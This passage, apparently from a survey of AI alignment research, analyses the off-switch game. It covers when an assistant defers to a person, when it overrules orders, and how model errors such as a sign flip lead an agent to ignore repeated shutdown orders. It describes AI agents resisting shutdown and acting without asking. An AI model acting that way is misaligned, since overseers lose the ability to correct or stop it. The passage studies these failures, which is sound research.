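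The first term is the benefit of corrections that depend on U. The slope π′(U) measures how much her chance of approving rises when the action gets slightly better for her, and E[π′(U)] is its average over the agent's beliefs. If she answered at random, the slope would be zero and only the loss would remain. The first term multiplies the average slope by σ², the variance of the agent's beliefs, because her answers are more useful when the agent is less certain about U.

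For a noisily rational person, the average slope equals E[π(1 − π)] / T. The quantity π(1 − π) is largest when her two possible answers are equally likely and close to zero when the agent can predict her answer. Predictable answers therefore add little to the first term. Very noisy answers also add little, because T is large and the slope is divided by it.

The table gives the two terms for an agent with μ = 10 and σ = 10.

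| Noise, T | Benefit of informative corrections | Loss if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.42 | 1.59 | 0.83 |
| 2.5 | 2.40 | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 3.03 | −1.25 |

As Harriet becomes noisier, she overrules Robbie more often and Robbie learns less from her corrections. In this example the two terms balance when T is exactly 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot such boundaries without giving a formula, but we can derive one for a noisily rational person. Deferring is best when T is below σ² / (2|μ|). To see why, take μ to be positive and compare a benefit of size u with a harm of the same size. Robbie's odds that U is u rather than −u are e^(2μu/σ²), and Harriet's odds of answering correctly are e^(u/T). Robbie should defer when her odds are better than its own. Because Robbie's belief follows a bell curve, the comparison gives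 the same result for every u.

All of this depends on the assumed shapes of the beliefs and the errors, and Wängberg and colleagues object that neither assumption is usually natural. The assumption about errors is more worrying, because higher stakes restore deference only if they make Harriet's errors rarer. She may pay more attention to a high-stakes decision, but she may also have more reason to lie about it, and the plan may be harder to understand. Suppose that 1 per cent of her answers are misleading however much is at stake. If Robbie is 99.5 per cent sure that an action is good, and the possible harm and benefit are the same size, it will act without asking her, whether they are worth 10 or 10 million.

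### An agent that learns from the person's choices

In the calculations above, Robbie's beliefs about U were given. Benavoli and colleagues have the agent learn them in a signalling game, where one player sends a message about something it knows to another player, who then acts. Here the message is a set of choices. In their example, a person who wants to make a good risotto compares recipes with different amounts of butter. From her comparisons, the agent estimates how much she would like each recipe and how uncertain that estimate is. It can then replace her usual recipe with a new one, keep the usual one, or let her decide.

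They find four cases.

| | The agent is certain of her utility | The agent is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The person never errs | Deferring is at least as good as anything else | Deferring is always best |
| The person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on her errors and the agent's uncertainty |

As Benavoli and colleagues say, their conclusions match those of the original game. They add a link to the methods engineers use to learn preferences. In 1,000 simulations, they generated a random utility function and gave the agent 30 noisy choices based on it. They compared four ways for the agent to form its beliefs. One kept only the most probable estimate of the person's utility, which they regard as equivalent to using an ordinary neural network. An agent using this method never deferred. The other three methods tracked uncertainty with varying degrees of exactness. Agents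 using them sometimes deferred, and their decisions differed little from one another.

The simulations suggest that a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none, which is useful because exact calculation is often impractical. An agent that keeps only its best estimate behaves as if it were certain, and such an agent provably never defers to someone who errs. The simulations don't show how often a deployed system would defer.

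They also gave the agent an advantage by making its prior the same distribution from which the person's utility was drawn, and both players knew this. Benavoli and colleagues doubt that this would be true in real applications. They leave open whether designers could use what they know about people to build priors that favour deferring, especially where the stakes are high.

### Whether the agent is right not to ask

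One could reply to Neth that an agent which expects a person to make mistakes shouldn't always defer to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has good reason to think it should drive to the school, and the child has little idea when stopping would be safer. If an agent's beliefs about U and about the person's errors are accurate, the person will be better off on average when the agent acts without asking in the cases the formulas specify.

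Neth accepts that Robbie may be acting rationally, and even that its reasoning may look fine to us if its prior is reasonable, but he replies that people now have to worry about the prior. The off-switch game was attractive because designers who couldn't write down a correct reward function could instead rely on an uncertain agent to let people correct it. But writing down a correct prior over people's preferences is presumably just as hard. If Harriet's answers are error-free, Robbie defers under almost any prior, as long as it gives some probability to benefit and some to harm. Once her answers can mislead, two priors that both meet this condition can lead to opposite behaviour.

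Two copies of Robbie are considering the same hotel, which would in fact be worth −5 to Harriet. Both are uncertain of her preferences and correctly believe that 5 per cent of her answers are misleading. One starts with the range from −40 to 60 and asks her, since it would tolerate errors up to 31 per cent. The other starts with the range from −10 to 90 and books at once. Its prior is too optimistic about hotels, so it doesn't ask the question that would probably have corrected it.

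I think the reply and Neth's answer are both right, but the reply is about what a well-informed agent should do. People want an off switch largely in case the agent is badly informed, and they get little protection against errors in the agent's beliefs if it uses those beliefs to decide whether to offer the switch.

Designers could try to compensate by making the agent less confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game in which an agent receives a noisy reading of a customer's preference. An agent that treated the reading as less reliable than it was had a stronger incentive to defer, but beyond a certain point it produced less value for the customer. The loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an agent that is too uncertain will be ineffective, while one that is too confident will be hard to correct. To avoid both,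 designers need to know how uncertain the agent should be, which is again the problem of choosing a good prior.

Neth also claims that failures to defer are likely in practice, because misleading signals are common. That doesn't follow from his argument. Whether an agent defers depends on how the error rate compares with L / (L + G), and he doesn't estimate that ratio for the decisions real agents face. If most of those decisions resemble the first hotel, agents will usually ask even people who make a lot of mistakes. He does show that deference isn't guaranteed, and for some decisions a single failure would be enough to do lasting damage.

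His example of such a decision comes from Russell. An agent has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange as a side effect. Suppose the plan is worth 100 if people can live with an orange sky and −1,000 if they can't. If the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they can't, G is 99 and L is 10, and it will ask as long as fewer than about 9 per cent of answers are misleading. If it puts that chance at one in 10,000, L is only 0.1, and it will ask only if fewer than about one answer in 1,000 is misleading. The size of a possible harm therefore protects people only if the agent thinks the harm is likely enough. If Robbie books a hotel Harriet doesn't want, she can complain, and Robbie can revise its beliefs before the next trip. If the agent is wrong about the sky, her complaint will still correct its beliefs, but the sky will stay orange.

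## Following orders or acting on a model of the person

So far, Robbie has faced one decision at a time. An assistant that works for Harriet for years will receive hundreds of instructions, and each one is evidence about her preferences. This gives Robbie an option that the off-switch game leaves out. It can compare Harriet's latest instruction with her earlier ones and do something else because it thinks she would like that better.

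### Obedience and autonomy advantage

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that receives a stream of orders. At each step the person orders an action, and the agent then chooses which action to take. As in the assistance game, they share a payoff that depends on θ, which only the person knows. Here θ is a list of weights, and an action's utility is the weighted sum of its features, such as a hotel's price and its distance from the beach. The agent must infer the weights from the person's orders. In most of the paper, one decision has no effect on the next, so the agent never needs to experiment.

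The agent's obedience is the probability that it does what the person has just ordered. Its autonomy advantage is the average amount by which its action is better for her than the action she ordered:

A = E[R(agent's action) − R(ordered action)].

The difference is zero whenever the agent follows the order, so the agent can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. A blindly obedient agent, one that follows every order, has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0.

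Suppose that on every trip Harriet can stay in a quiet hotel or a central one. One kind is always worth 10 more to her than the other, and Robbie starts with no idea which. She orders the wrong kind 10 per cent of the time, at random. Robbie should follow her first order, because that order is its only evidence of what she prefers. If her first two orders are for quiet hotels and her third is for a central one, the odds that she prefers quiet are 9 to 1, and Robbie should book a quiet hotel despite her latest order.

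| Harriet's error rate | Obedience at the third order | Advantage at the third order | Obedience in the long run | Advantage in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 91 per cent | 0.72 | 90 per cent | 1 |
| 30 per cent | 79 per cent | 0.84 | 70 per cent | 3 |

A more careless Harriet leaves Robbie more to gain in the end, but Robbie takes longer to achieve that gain because her orders are worse evidence. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They drew the weights and the features at random from standard bell curves, with 10 features and 10 possible actions at each step. The person was noisily rational with T = 2, so she would order the better of two actions 88 per cent of the time if it was better by 4. As the agent heard more orders, its advantage rose and its obedience fell, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

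### The case for disobedience

Milli and colleagues prove that an agent with a correct model does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. The best agent updates its posterior over θ after each order and takes the action with the highest average utility under that posterior. Choosing freely can't be worse on average because the agent can still follow the order, as in I. J. Good's theorem about free information.

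They also prove that the best agent always obeys if and only if the person is rational. If she never errs, the ordered action is best under every θ consistent with her order, so it is also best on average. If she does err, an agent that learns θ will eventually recognise some of her mistakes. This second half of the proof assumes that her orders eventually reveal θ. They may never do so if a habit of thrift produces the same orders as a taste for modest hotels, and the best agent might then keep obeying a person who is regularly wrong.

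With that exception, an agent that blindly obeys a person who makes mistakes gives up the chance to do better than the person's own decisions, as Milli and colleagues describe. This loss may be worth accepting, because the argument against blind obedience relies on the agent having the right model of the person.

### How the agent weighs the first orders

Working out a full posterior can take too much computation, so Milli and colleagues also study an agent that uses the maximum likelihood estimate. This estimate is the set of weights that makes the orders the agent has received most probable, regardless of how plausible those weights seemed beforehand.

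Suppose Robbie is 95 per cent sure that Harriet prefers quiet hotels, but her first order is to book a central one. If one in ten of her orders is wrong, the odds are still 19 to 9 in favour of quiet. Robbie would overrule the order if it used its full posterior, but with maximum likelihood it would ignore its 95 per cent prior and book the central hotel. Milli and colleagues prove that, when a person is noisily rational, the maximum likelihood agent will follow their first order if some agent that acts on an estimate of their preferences, θ, would follow it. They see this as giving people the benefit of the doubt when the agent knows least.

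Maximum likelihood also protects the agent when it misjudges how careless the person is. A noisily rational person's choices depend only on θ divided by T, so if Robbie thinks Harriet is twice as careless as she is, it will estimate every weight at twice its real size, which doesn't change which hotel is best. If Robbie uses its full posterior instead, it has to weigh her orders against its prior, and the result depends on how careless it thinks she is. In the example above, it overrules her if it thinks one order in ten is wrong but obeys if it thinks one in twenty-five is, since the odds then become 19 to 24.

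This protects only against a wrong assumption about the amount of noise. It doesn't help if Harriet's errors follow a different pattern from the one Robbie's model assumes, or if she cares about something the model leaves out.

### An agent that lacks a feature

Suppose a hotel has small, medium and large rooms, and the larger rooms have better views. If Harriet cares only about size and view, then whatever weights she gives them, the best room is the largest or the smallest, or all three are equally good. If she orders the medium room, a Robbie that knows only about size and view will think she made a mistake.

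But Harriet has a bad knee, and the medium rooms are the only ones near the lift. Over ten visits she orders a medium room eight times and a large one twice. Robbie learns nothing from the medium orders about whether she likes bigger or smaller rooms, so it relies on the two large orders. It concludes that she slightly prefers large rooms and is very careless, and from then on it books a large room whatever she orders. If a medium room is worth 10 to her and a large one 4, obeying her orders would give her 8.8 on average, while Robbie's policy gives her 4, an autonomy advantage of −4.8. A hundred more orders in the same proportion would make Robbie more certain of its conclusion.

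Milli and colleagues tested this by giving their simulated agent too few features or too many. When features were missing, the agent was less obedient than it would have been with the correct model, and it could serve the person worse than blind obedience would have. We estimate from their settings that an agent that knew all 10 weights would earn nearly 5 per decision on average, and one that always obeyed would earn a little over 3. An agent that knew 2 of the weights perfectly but couldn't see the other 8 features would earn only about 2.

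Irrelevant extra features instead made the agent more obedient, and it still ended up with the greatest possible advantage. An agent with many features can usually find weights under which a surprising order makes sense, so it has less reason to treat the order as a mistake. As it receives more orders, its estimated weights for the irrelevant features shrink towards zero. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers who are unsure should give the agent a more complex model.

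That advice may not carry over to systems that learn from many people at once. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse reward models that fit a single score to the pooled judgements of many raters. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. A crude model that can't distinguish answer 1 from answer 3 has to score them equally, and so misses a real preference. A richer model can distinguish all three, but no scores fit, because 1 would have to score higher than 2, 2 higher than 3, and 3 higher than 1. Dong and colleagues prove that adding detail reduces the first kind of error and tends to increase the second. In their experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a model of intermediate detail often fitted best. They measured how well the models predicted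 judgements, not how obedient an agent would be. The cycles come from disagreement between people, so the original advice still seems sound for an assistant with one user whose preferences are consistent.

### Testing for missing features

An agent that lacks a feature would do better to obey, but it needs a way to tell that the feature is missing. Milli and colleagues propose a test based on their result that a maximum likelihood agent with the right features nearly always follows the first order it hears. The agent begins with a trial period in which it follows every order and works out whether it would have obeyed each one if it had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably leaves something out, and it goes on obeying after the trial ends.

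In the hotel with the lift, Robbie would have followed Harriet's two orders for large rooms but none of her eight orders for medium ones. It therefore fails the test badly, so it keeps booking the rooms she asks for. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of agents that lacked features and did not worsen the results of agents that had all of them.

The test works only for agents that use maximum likelihood. Milli and colleagues don't know of a simple check for an agent that uses its full posterior, since a strong prior can make even an agent with a correct model ignore a first order. The test also examines each order separately. With enough features, Robbie could explain almost any single order, even if no set of weights explained all ten. Extra features that make an agent more obedient could therefore also make it harder for the agent to detect a missing one.

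A later method measures how well the agent can explain the person's behaviour as a whole. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have a robot estimate both the person's objective and how careless she seems. In their example, someone keeps pushing a robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's model doesn't include distance from the table. If she looks careless under every objective the robot can represent, it concludes that none of them explains her behaviour and changes its estimate very little. That is sensible when it is learning how to carry cups, but an agent that responded to a shutdown order in the same way would learn almost nothing from it and carry on.

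Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. A robot may explain the person's behaviour fairly well with the features it has and mistake the rest for noise. They expect this to happen more often with richer models, and think that only a lot more human input could expose it.

A robot can also ask about preferences it is unsure of. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot compares several demonstrations of a task. If a person always keeps a cup upright, she presumably cares about that. If the cup's distance from a laptop varies a lot, she may not care about the laptop or may not have been paying attention to it. The robot tells her which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), the robot shows her two ways of doing the task that differ in that feature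 and asks which she prefers. In simulations with few questions, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8 per cent.

Both methods start from a list of candidate features that a designer or a language model supplies. They can find a feature on the list that the person's demonstrations left unclear. Robbie could ask Harriet about nearness to the lift only if that feature were already on its list.

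### How much a wrong model matters

An agent can also be wrong about how people choose. If the only rooms left faced the street, Harriet's booking shows nothing about whether she likes street noise, but a Robbie that thought every room was available would conclude that she does. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines such errors. In the most extreme case, the agent becomes more confident in the opposite of what the person wants. Some errors about the available choices do far less harm than others, so designers may be able to favor the safer ones.

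The type of irrationality matters too. In simulations reported in *Human irrationality* (2021), treating everyone as noisily rational made the inferred rewards less accurate, and this effect was much larger than that of the irrationality itself. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so she took a small reward nearby because she couldn't see a larger one farther away. An agent that assumed she could see both concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good as the larger one.

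People may also value something because of what it leads to. Harriet is happy to reach the airport because her holiday starts there. An agent that concluded she values being at airports for its own sake might keep her at one instead of helping her go on holiday. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that a standard method of learning rewards makes this mistake, and that even a slight confusion of means with ends can lead to very bad behaviour.

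Every model of a person is wrong to some degree, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the weights the agent infers. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that it can when actions vary continuously. But the person would have to deviate from the model at precisely the actions the agent happened to observe, which they consider unlikely. They also prove that the error in the weights is on average at most proportional to the error in the model, under a condition that roughly means a person never becomes less likely to choose something because it has become better for her. Some simple navigation problems don't meet this condition. In their experiments, which included a game of landing a spacecraft and data from real players, small errors in the model led to small errors in the weights.

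Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are less hopeful. They prove that under the standard models, even a tiny mistake about how much a person discounts the future can produce a large error in the inferred rewards, even with unlimited data. In the example of Harriet's walk to work, suppose her discount factor is 0.99 but the observer assumes it is 1. The observer can't rule out a shaping bonus of 1,000 for entering the park and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it, because the two cancel out at a factor of 1. At her real discount factor, the penalty counts for only 990, which leaves a gain of 10 for walking through the park. That gain would send her through the park even if she prefers the high street by 2.

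These results conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of weights best fits the person's behaviour, which excludes giant bonuses that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including implausible ones. An agent can probably tolerate small errors about how people choose if its designers have already narrowed down what people might want. But if they have excluded something that matters, as with the lift, a better model of how people choose won't restore it.

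Acting on a wrong model can do more harm than the size of its errors suggests, because the agent looks for the highest-scoring action and may find one whose score is too high. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a learned reward as a mixture of what people find acceptable and an irrelevant feature that happened to accompany it. Suppose people accept one answer 60 per cent of the time and another, more flattering answer 50 per cent of the time. If acceptability makes up 80 per cent of the score and flattery 20 per cent, the first answer scores 0.48 and the second 0.60. A system that started by giving each answer half the time would move almost entirely to the worse one. An obedient agent avoids this danger because it doesn't search for the highest-scoring action.

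### A sign error

In the simulations with missing features, the agent lost some value that it would have gained by following the person's orders. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a wrong model can also make an agent ignore an order to shut down. In his example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and bases her orders on it, and the agent assumes that she makes very few mistakes.

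There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. If they did, the faulty agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, and does not know that its reward function may contain an error.

| | The risky action is really worth 2 | The risky action is really worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agent (90 per cent) | Takes the risky action, worth 2 | Takes the safe action, worth 1 |
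| Faulty agent (10 per cent) | Takes the risky action, worth 2 | Takes the risky action, worth −50 |

The last case has a probability of 10 per cent × 50 per cent = 5 per cent, and it lowers the average result by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the others can't make up for that loss. If we ignore the person's rare mistakes, her best orders give an average of about −1.05, and she would be better off without the agent.

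Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, which is worth 0, after the agent has started the risky action but before it does any harm. This makes no difference, because the faulty agent thinks carrying on is worth 2 or 54 and so treats the order as one of the person's rare mistakes.

This agent is uncertain about θ, as the Berkeley proposal recommends, but both possibilities it considers are good. In terms of the off-switch game, L is zero, so the theorem's condition isn't met and the agent has no reason to defer.

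Milli and colleagues prove that disobedience does no harm on average if the agent's posterior is correct, but this guarantee fails for a related reason. The faulty agent calculates correctly from a wrong reward function, so it expects to gain each time it overrules the person, even though this leaves her worse off.

### Why more orders do not help

The faulty agent does not grow suspicious if the person keeps telling it to stop. Under its own reward function, the risky action is best whether θ is 0 or 1, so an order to stop is a mistake in either case and equally improbable in both. Even a hundred such orders do not change the odds it gives to the two values of θ, just as Harriet's bookings did not change Robbie's odds when a habit and a taste predicted the same choices. But one of Robbie's two explanations was true, while the faulty agent is considering only false ones.

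A little doubt would change this. Suppose the agent thought that the person gave a wrong order one time in 200, and that its formula had a one in a thousand chance of having the wrong sign. Her first order to stop would be 199 times as probable if the sign was wrong and θ was 1 as otherwise. After two such orders, the odds would be about 20 to 1 that the risky action was harmful, and the agent would stop. A defender of the Berkeley proposal could say that Carey's agent isn't uncertain enough.

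Carey accepts that the theorems would apply to an agent that was uncertain about everything that could matter, but doubts that anyone could build one. Reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values would take far too much computation, so designers would have to use shortcuts, and each shortcut could contain an error. The error could be in the reward function, the prior, or how the agent discounts the future. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites Carey's point as a limit on what the off-switch result can guarantee.

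The test for missing features would probably catch the sign error if the agent had a trial period. Under the faulty formula, no value of θ makes the safe action best, so every order to take it would count as evidence against the model. But the person has to give such an order during the trial. If the first dangerous decision comes after the trial ends, an agent that has followed ten harmless orders will already have passed the test.

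Carey also describes an error that the test can't detect however long the trial lasts. A person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the agent's model treats the two as the same action. Her choices always match the agent's predictions, so it passes with a perfect score. When it starts to act for itself, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the agent will pass the test but never shut down when ordered to.

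### Two conclusions about obedience

Milli and colleagues conclude that agents should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that while models of people are poor, designers should make agents err towards obedience. They propose including extra features in the agent's model, estimating preferences by maximum likelihood, and starting with a trial period. Whether such an agent obeys still depends on its own estimates and on a test it runs with its own model.

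Carey concludes that shutdown shouldn't depend on the model. A person presses an off switch when she thinks something has gone wrong with the agent, and the fault may be in the reasoning it would use to decide whether to obey her. Carey wants a small, separate part of the system to carry out the order. This part should be simple enough for engineers to verify, and it should work even if the reward function, the prior and the list of actions are all wrong.

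For most orders, acting on a model of the person is more useful. If Robbie wrongly overrules Harriet about a hotel room, she has one bad night, and an assistant that corrects some of her mistakes may be worth that. An order to shut down is different because it matters most when the agent's model is wrong, which is also when the agent's judgment of the order is least reliable. Carey has the better argument on this point, and Milli and colleagues' results don't contradict it, since their simulations measure average reward over ordinary decisions.

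Carey's approach also has a drawback. A self-driving car needs some model of who is giving orders if it is to distinguish its owner from the toddler it is taking to preschool. A shutdown mechanism that bypassed this model would let either of them stop the car, unless engineers also controlled who could reach the switch.

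## What happens when the person and the agent know different things

A person may know exactly what she wants and still switch the agent off at the wrong time, because the agent has seen something she hasn't. Suppose Harriet turns down a hotel because she remembers building work next door, but Robbie has just read that the builders finished last week. Her answer is honest and reasonable given her preferences and what she knows, but it rejects a hotel she would have enjoyed.

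This can't happen in the original off-switch game, which assumes that the person knows U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and keeps nearly everything else.

### Who sees what

The game starts with a randomly chosen state of the world, which determines how good the action would be. The state includes the person's preferences and outside facts, such as whether the builders have left. The person and the agent each observe part of the state. The moves are the same as in the original game, and they still share one payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

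Both players know the probabilities and the payoffs. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest average payoff. The person is rational and neither player gains by misleading the other, so if the agent doesn't defer, it is because of what each of them can see.

In the main example, Harriet wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Robbie has code to delete them, and only Robbie knows whether it is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0, and the table shows what running the code is worth for each combination.

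| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Harriet has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one just fails to delete the files.

Suppose Robbie always defers. If Harriet has version 1.0, running the code is worth 3 or −5 with equal probability, an average of −1, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth −1 or 5, an average of 2, so she approves. Each version is equally likely, so always deferring is worth 1 on average.

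Harriet and Robbie do better if Robbie runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. With modern code, Harriet refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, which is worth 2.5 on average. The overall average is 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. Harriet answers as before, so the whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which is worth 3 and which she would have refused.

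### Knowing what you want and knowing what will happen

When Robbie has legacy code, Harriet's answers would always be wrong. She would refuse the code on version 1.0, where U is 3, and approve it on version 2.0, where U is −1. When the code is modern, she is always right. An observer who compared her answers with the results would conclude that she errs half the time, although her reasoning is always correct.

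Robbie can't fix this by learning more about Harriet's preferences. Both players know the table, so Robbie already knows exactly how much she dislikes a crash. Each of them is unsure only about a fact that the other can see.

Perfect access therefore requires the person to know enough about what an action will do, as well as to be honest and know her own preferences. Harriet is clear about the outcome she wants, with the files gone and the computer working. Her yes or no shows whether the code serves that preference only if she knows enough about the code's effects. Otherwise, it shows whether running the code looks worthwhile on average, given the facts she has.

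A defender of deference could reply that there is no problem with Robbie acting without asking, because this is better for Harriet on average and she would agree to it in advance. Garber and colleagues accept that, by definition, the best policies maximise the payoff. They answer that designers should understand an agent's incentives to avoid shutdown whether or not shutdown would be good, and that the payoff in a model may leave out some of what a person wants.

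The model also treats running a script without asking and disabling an off switch as the same move. *The Oversight Game* summarises the result as showing that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. That describes the model accurately, but the file example is a mild case, since the worst legacy code can do is fail. The arrangement becomes dangerous if Robbie's private information is wrong. If it mistakes modern code for legacy code, it will run the code without asking, which crashes Harriet's computer half the time.

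### When one side knows at least as much as the other

Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent's observation adds nothing useful to what the person can see, there is a best pair of policies in which the agent always defers. They also prove that if the person's observation adds nothing useful to the agent's, there is a best pair in which the agent never defers. In both limiting cases, the better-informed player can make the decision alone, even without knowing everything about the state.

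The original off-switch game is an example of the first result, because the person knows U and the agent knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. The second result is harder to apply than it looks, because the state includes the person's preferences. Even an agent with excellent sensors has a reason to consult her if it is unsure what she likes.

Most decisions fall between these extremes. Harriet knows what she wants from a weekend away, while Robbie has read every review of the hotel. Robbie doesn't always defer more when Harriet learns more, or when it knows less itself.

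In a variant of the file example, Harriet's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and Robbie's code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose Harriet can see only the first digit of the version number. She refuses if it is 1, because running the code is then worth −0.75 on average, and approves if it is 2. Robbie does best by always deferring, which is worth 1 on average. If Robbie ran type A code without asking, it would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1, a loss her refusal would have prevented.

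Now suppose Harriet can see the whole version number. On version 1.1 the code is worth 0.5 on average, so she starts to approve it. That includes type A code, which is worth −2 on that version, so asking her no longer prevents that loss. Compared with asking, running type A code directly gains Robbie 1 on version 1.0 and loses nothing. Robbie's best policy is now to run type A code without asking and defer only about type B. This policy is worth 4/3 on average, compared with 7/6 for always deferring. The extra information makes Harriet better off, and Robbie asks her less often.

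Taking information away from the agent can also make it defer less. In another example, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant can see how many bugs there are. Again, all six combinations of skill level and number of bugs are equally likely.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
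|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

If the assistant can tell all three levels apart, it should fix the code without asking when there are many bugs and ask otherwise. When asked, a novice will approve and an expert will refuse, so the assistant gets every case right. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it should ask only when there are few bugs. In the other cases, an expert who planned to refuse would block the fix worth 2 as well as the one worth −1, so the assistant does better on average by going ahead without asking. It then asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

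Giving either player more information never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies. Garber and colleagues derive this from a theorem of Ehud Lehrer and colleagues, and it extends I. J. Good's result on free information to two players with a shared goal. But the theorem doesn't determine how often the agent should ask. Extra information lets the players choose more precisely which cases to act in, and the best choice may require the agent to ask more often or less often.

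### What a question tells the person

One remedy is to let Harriet and Robbie talk. In the first file example, if Robbie can tell Harriet whether the code is legacy or modern, it can always defer, and the average payoff rises from 7/4 to 2, the highest possible. If Harriet can instead tell Robbie her version number, it never needs to defer, and the average payoff is also 2. In general, a player who can share everything it has observed can leave the decision to the other.

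Deferring already conveys some information. If Robbie runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, Harriet can infer from the question that the code is modern. If Robbie can also send a message, it may be best to ask in different cases. Garber and colleagues show that a small increase in what the agent can communicate may make it defer less.

Suppose Robbie has one of three plans and Harriet is in one of four situations, with all twelve combinations equally likely. The table follows their example, except that one plan is worth 1.5 instead of 1. With the original value, always deferring does exactly as well as the policy that defers less.

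| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Situation 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Situation 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Situation 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If Robbie can't send a message, it should always defer. Harriet can't tell the plans apart, so she approves only in situation 4, and the average payoff is 2.5.

If Robbie can show Harriet a red or a green light, it should use the colours to distinguish plan 1 from plan 2 and carry out plan 3 without asking, which is worth about 3.29 on average. It could still defer every time by letting plans 2 and 3 share a colour, but that is worth 3.25, because Harriet would then refuse plan 3 in situation 3. With a third colour, Robbie can identify every plan and should again always defer, for an average of about 3.46.

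The change in behaviour can be large even though the difference between 3.29 and 3.25 is small. Garber and colleagues can make plan 3 common enough that adding a second colour takes the agent from always asking to almost never asking. They also give an example in which limiting what the person can say makes the agent defer less. Designers therefore can't assume that a slightly better channel will make the agent defer slightly more, even though a complete channel would allow it to defer every time.

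A question also helps only if the person draws the right conclusion from it. In Tong's warehouse example, the operator can't see the damaged shelf and thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance of a hazard. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects letting the robot go ahead to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If she doesn't treat a question as a warning, she will let it go ahead even when it asks. A robot that foresees this has no reason to accept the penalty for asking, so it pulls the item and the stack falls. Tong's analysis of repeated rounds suggests that she can become more suspicious by seeing what happens, or by learning that the robot asks when something is wrong.

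Garber and colleagues also study a person who ignores what a question implies, and they think this behavior is often more realistic. The surprising results about files and bugs still hold, because she gives the same answers in those examples. But more information can now make her worse off. Suppose an action is of type A or B and belongs to one of three classes. Only Robbie can see the type, and only Harriet has information about the class.

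| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Class 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Class 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell all three classes apart, she approves only class 1, since class 2 looks bad on average. Robbie always defers, and the average payoff is 1/3. If she can only tell whether the action is in class 3, she approves everything else, because classes 1 and 2 together look slightly good. Robbie then asks about type A and switches itself off for type B, which raises the average to 1/2. She does better with less information because she unknowingly relies on Robbie to stop the bad actions in class 2.

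### How far the results reach

The examples show what can happen, but Garber and colleagues don't establish whether such cases are common. Their game lasts one round, the person is rational, feedback is free, and both players receive exactly the same payoff. They note that earlier work found new incentives to avoid shutdown when the interaction continues beyond one round. But repetition could also help, since Harriet would need to tell Robbie her version number only once.

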